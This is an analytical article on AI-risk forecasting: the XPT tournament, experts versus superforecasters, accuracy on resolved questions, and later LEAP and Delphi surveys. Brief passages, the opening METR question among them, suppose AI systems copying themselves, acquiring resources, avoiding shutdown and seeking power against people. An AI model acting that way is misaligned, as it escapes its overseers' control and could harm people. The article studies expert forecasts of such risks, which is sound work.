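One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if such a finding came, and the concerned participants would worry less if years passed without one. The team paired each sceptic with each concerned participant to measure how much the answer would narrow their disagreement. For the median pair, it would on average reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points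 to about 21.5.

The effect is small partly because the sceptics thought a positive finding so unlikely. Karger says they gave it about a 1% chance, and that it would raise their forecast of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. That is a tenfold increase, but a 1% chance of a rise of 0.9 percentage points adds less than 0.01 points on average. The measure estimates how much agreement to expect by 2030, so it can give little weight to evidence that is unlikely to appear but would matter a great deal if it did.

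The answers to other questions would have changed only one group's forecasts. The most informative questions for the concerned group were mostly about alignment research, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and real examples of AI systems seeking power. The sceptics were generally unpersuaded by theoretical arguments and wanted evidence of actual dangerous behaviour. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress take up much of the public debate, but learning about them would have done little to narrow the disagreement.

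### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer when FRI asked about the next 1,000 years. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI, and the median sceptic gave 30%. Both groups also thought AI would very likely outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with medians of 88% for the concerned and 90% for the sceptics.

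Karger concludes that much of the disagreement is about when AI will become dangerous. The participants' other answers support this conclusion. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

But the thousand-year question also covered milder outcomes, including a 50% fall in population and a large drop in human well-being, neither of which would count as an existential catastrophe. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3% of risk would fall before 2100, about 19 times their 0.12% for existential catastrophe. They must have expected most of the danger to come later, or to take a milder form, or both, and the survey results don't show which. The near agreement shows that the sceptics took AI seriously as a long-run danger, but not that they agreed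 with the concerned group about extinction and differed only on when it would happen.

Rosenberg and colleagues attribute some of the remaining disagreement to beliefs that are not specific to AI. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and so thought a sudden end to humanity improbable. The concerned participants started from what happened to other species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, and they were more willing to trust an argument with many steps. Someone can learn a lot about AI without giving up either starting point. Few participants reported changing their minds because of such a comparison, but one concerned participant lowered their forecast after learning more about how often other species had gone extinct once humans appeared.

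## Whether evidence on accuracy supports the experts' numbers

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, but XPT data show how accurately participants predicted one another's answers and events that have since happened.

### Predicting other people's forecasts

FRI rewarded participants for predicting what the experts and superforecasters would say about the distant future. In both groups, the people who did this best tended to think the risks were lower. Hadshar compares the best-scoring fifth of each group with the group as a whole.

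| Group | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| All AI experts (30 and 29 answers) | 12% | 3% |
| The 5 best-scoring AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |
| All superforecasters (88) | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| The 16 best-scoring superforecasters | 1.82% | 0.088% |

The five AI experts who best predicted other people's forecasts thought extinction about a twelfth as likely as AI experts in general did. If people with that skill are also good at predicting the distant future, the AI experts' forecast of 3% is probably too high. Hadshar mentions evidence that such people are more accurate on short-run questions, but nobody knows whether they are more accurate over decades.

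Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference, even though five people are a tiny sample and their median is just the third-highest answer. If the AI experts' forecasts, apart from the two very low ones, were spread roughly evenly from 0.1% to near certainty, five or six of the 29 would have been at or below 0.24%. Five experts picked at random would then have a median that low only about 2% to 5% of the time.

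A more likely explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do. If two experts assume that superforecasters share their estimates of extinction risk, the one whose estimate is 0.3% will be nearly right about the superforecasters, while the one whose estimate is 20% will be too high by a factor of about 50. The first expert will score better without knowing any more about AI.

The superforecasters scored higher than the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, which would help them predict each other's forecasts even if it didn't help them foresee anything else.

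The participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-run forecasts. Karger and colleagues attribute this to people seeking confirmation of their views when nobody can soon check whether their forecasts are accurate. But this finding is hardly independent of the reciprocal scores, because anyone who overestimates other people's forecasts will score badly by definition. Working among colleagues who all worry about AI could produce the same error without any biased search for evidence. And if distant deadlines do encourage people to confirm what they already believe, they may have affected the sceptics too, who had the same deadlines and changed their minds just as little.

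### Forecasts with known outcomes

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published in September 2025, covers the 38 of the XPT's 172 questions that had resolved by then. Four of them were about progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| AI measure | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, a test of competition-style mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
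| MMLU, multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY, questions about long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

The AI experts did better on all four, though they too thought each result less likely than not. The four results are not independent evidence, because they all largely reflect the same surprise, that language models improved very quickly. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally about AI progress, and who counted the results as one piece of evidence with a ratio of 2.5, should now put about 72% of their trust in the experts. Treating the results as independent would mean multiplying the four ratios, which gives about 65 and would raise that share to over 98%.

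The AI experts' lead in accuracy may also partly reflect a general tendency among specialists to expect fast progress in their own field, which happened to be correct for AI. On climate technology, the experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but this made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the climate experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the climate experts 0.60 million.

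Over all the resolved questions, experts answering in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters on average failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen.

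The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether more accurate participants held different views about the risks by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. This weakens the argument from reciprocal scoring. If people who predict others well are less worried because they are better forecasters, people who forecast real events well should be less worried too.

However, the lack of a correlation is only weak evidence that accuracy and views about AI risk are unrelated. Nearly everyone scores well on a question about an unlikely event that doesn't happen, so such questions do little to separate skilled forecasters from lucky ones. With 38 questions of this kind, a real but modest link could easily go unnoticed.

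Not all practised forecasters share the superforecasters' view, either. Hadshar lists forecasts from the online platform Metaculus of a 3.99% chance that an AI failure kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 1.9% chance of extinction. Both fall between the medians of the XPT's two groups, the first closer to the superforecasters' and the second closer to the AI experts'.

### How worried forecasters did in 2025

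A survey by the AI Digest, a newsletter and website about AI, is a more direct test of whether people who worry about AI exaggerate its progress. In it, 421 people gave forecasts about 2025. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every job better than humans would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters did not generally exaggerate AI progress. The median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40%, against an actual 40.7%). It was too high for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software (88% against 80.9%), and too low for Cybench, a test of hacking (62% against 82%). The forecasters also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual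 $30.4 billion.

They did overestimate how much other people would worry. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Karger and colleagues found a similar error in the XPT. The people who made it in this survey were fairly accurate about the technology itself, so misjudging public opinion about AI is poor evidence that someone has misjudged AI.

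The survey had few sceptics for comparison and covered only a year. Respondents who expected machines to surpass people at every job by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected this later.

### From faster progress to greater risk

The AI experts could be right about how fast AI improves and still wrong about how dangerous it will be. A test score measures what a system can do when asked. The chance of extinction also depends on whether the system would use its abilities against people and whether people could stop it. Someone can expect AI to surpass humans at everything by 2035 and also expect its makers to control it.

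The superforecasters' own answers suggest how much their forecasts should rise if AI progress is faster. Those who answered the survey after the tournament gave a median of 0.225% for AI extinction by 2100, and 1% for extinction from any cause if AGI arrives by 2070. A superforecaster who held those views and became certain of AGI by 2070 should therefore raise their forecast of AI extinction to about 1% at most, a third of the experts' 3%. The figure might be higher if AGI arrived in 2030, because it would have longer to do harm before 2100, or lower, because the 1% includes extinction from other causes. Either way, the surprises of 2022 to 2025 can close only part of the gap between the groups.

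These results could still reasonably increase trust in the experts. Many sceptics assume that the world will change slowly because it usually does, and that assumption failed on the four AI measures. Someone's record on AI is arguably the best guide to their judgement about it, and a good record on foreign elections doesn't make up for a poor record on AI. Sceptics can reply that extinction is only partly a question about AI. It also depends on governments, companies and how fast people adopt new technology, and superforecasters have more experience of forecasting some of those.

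Both arguments have some force, but on balance the four AI results should move a neutral reader somewhat towards the experts, because the superforecasters' low estimates depended partly on expecting slower progress. The results are no reason to go above the experts' numbers, and they don't show how likely advanced AI is to kill people if it arrives.

AI has since gone far beyond the tests in the tournament. In May 2026, METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. AI has also moved from olympiad problems to research mathematics. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites a collection of manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 and a *Le Monde* headline in which a researcher complains that the company has "annihilated my field of research".

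Superforecasters have changed their views in response to this kind of progress. In 2022 they expected an advanced AI system in 2060, 14 years later than the experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in April and May 2026. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), gives medians of 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts, assuming that AGI arrives this century. The definitions and the people differ, so the dates don't measure how much anyone's views changed. But on the panel, superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than experts do.

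The same panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised for comparing technologies. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 levels and the experts' by 0.20, which roughly halved the gap between them. The superforecasters' low XPT forecasts and the experts' high ones both date from before ChatGPT, and neither group would necessarily repeat them today.

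### What the 2030 questions can add

The next large set of XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The AI experts put the probability at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%. The result will favour the experts by a factor of nine if he has, but the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09 if he hasn't, because both groups thought he probably wouldn't.

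The absence of an AI catastrophe by 2030 would be even weaker evidence that the experts were too worried. The experts gave that outcome a 99.65% probability and the superforecasters gave it 99.99%, so it would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.003.

Questions about the economy may be more useful, because the two groups disagreed more about AI's economic effects than about its abilities. FRI asked for forecasts of American spending on computer research and development, the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of the American economy that comes from software and information services. The results should show whether people and companies adopt AI as slowly as the superforecasters expected.

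### Expert forecasts since 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) describes LEAP as a three-year survey of leading AI experts, superforecasters and the public. LEAP includes the question closest to the XPT's, with the same threshold of deaths. The table compares its experts' 2026 forecasts under slow and rapid progress with the XPT medians.

| AI catastrophe | XPT AI experts, 2022 | LEAP experts, slow progress | LEAP experts, rapid progress |
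|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.35% | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 12% | 2% | 10% |

The XPT medians for 2030 and 2050 fall within the panel's range, and the 2100 median of 12% is just above it. This is fair evidence that the 12% was not peculiar to the 32 AI specialists who joined the tournament.

The two scenarios can't be combined into one forecast, because the panel's published figures don't give the probability of each. FRI at first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...* (2025) pointed out that the question had asked what percentage of panellists would choose that scenario as the best description of 2030. Someone could answer 23% because they were certain that 23% of the panel would choose it, or because they saw a 23% chance that everyone would. FRI later revised its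 wording.

The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%. Superforecasters thus thought serious harm from AI was likely, and were slightly more pessimistic than the experts. The disagreement between the XPT groups was about far larger harms.

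A survey with a much looser definition of catastrophe has produced much higher numbers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons in between. The experts estimated the probability of a catastrophe by 2030. Catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable intangible harm, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

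On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from AI systems with dangerous capabilities if organisations and governments carry on as they are, and a 21% chance for weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm. Assuming practical, affordable safety measures, they put both at about 12%. Their estimate for AI misalignment, the risk closest to the one that many XPT participants debated, fell from about 17% to 9%.

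Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the Delphi study's result as a 20% chance, within five years, that AI would acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions". That is about 60 times the XPT experts' 0.35% for 2030, but an XPT catastrophe requires about 800 million deaths, while a $100 billion loss would count in the Delphi study even if nobody died. The Delphi figures are also means, which a few very worried experts can raise a great deal. Saeri and colleagues warn that comparison with the XPT is difficult. However, they attribute its 3% figure for extinction to the tournament's forecasters in general, when it was the AI experts' median.

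The 24 probabilities can't be added up either. Many of the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone build a biological weapon could count under both of the top two risks. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, and nobody asked them for the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen.

LEAP provides a rough check on the Delphi numbers. Its experts gave a 62% chance that the smaller disaster will happen by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that, if it does, it will happen by 2031. Together, these imply a probability of about 16% by 2031. This is lower than the Delphi average for dangerous capabilities alone, even though LEAP's threshold is 50 deaths and the Delphi study's is a million. Part of the difference may come from intangible harms, which only the Delphi study counted, and from its use of means. Still, the comparison suggests that the Delphi figures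 are on the high side.

Some individual researchers have given far higher estimates. Klainerman cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the chance of human extinction at about 50% without giving a date. He also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates show that some well-informed people are extremely worried, but at least one of the XPT's AI experts was already close to certain. Without a sample of these researchers' colleagues, we can't tell from the estimates what the typical expert believes.

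The larger surveys share a weakness that more respondents would not fix. Karger told Rodriguez that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the XPT's numbers might be too high or too low. If asking for percentages inflates estimates of unlikely events, it could do so in every survey that asks that way. LEAP's agreement with the XPT is therefore better evidence of how AI experts answer FRI's questions than of how likely AI is to kill a tenth of humanity.
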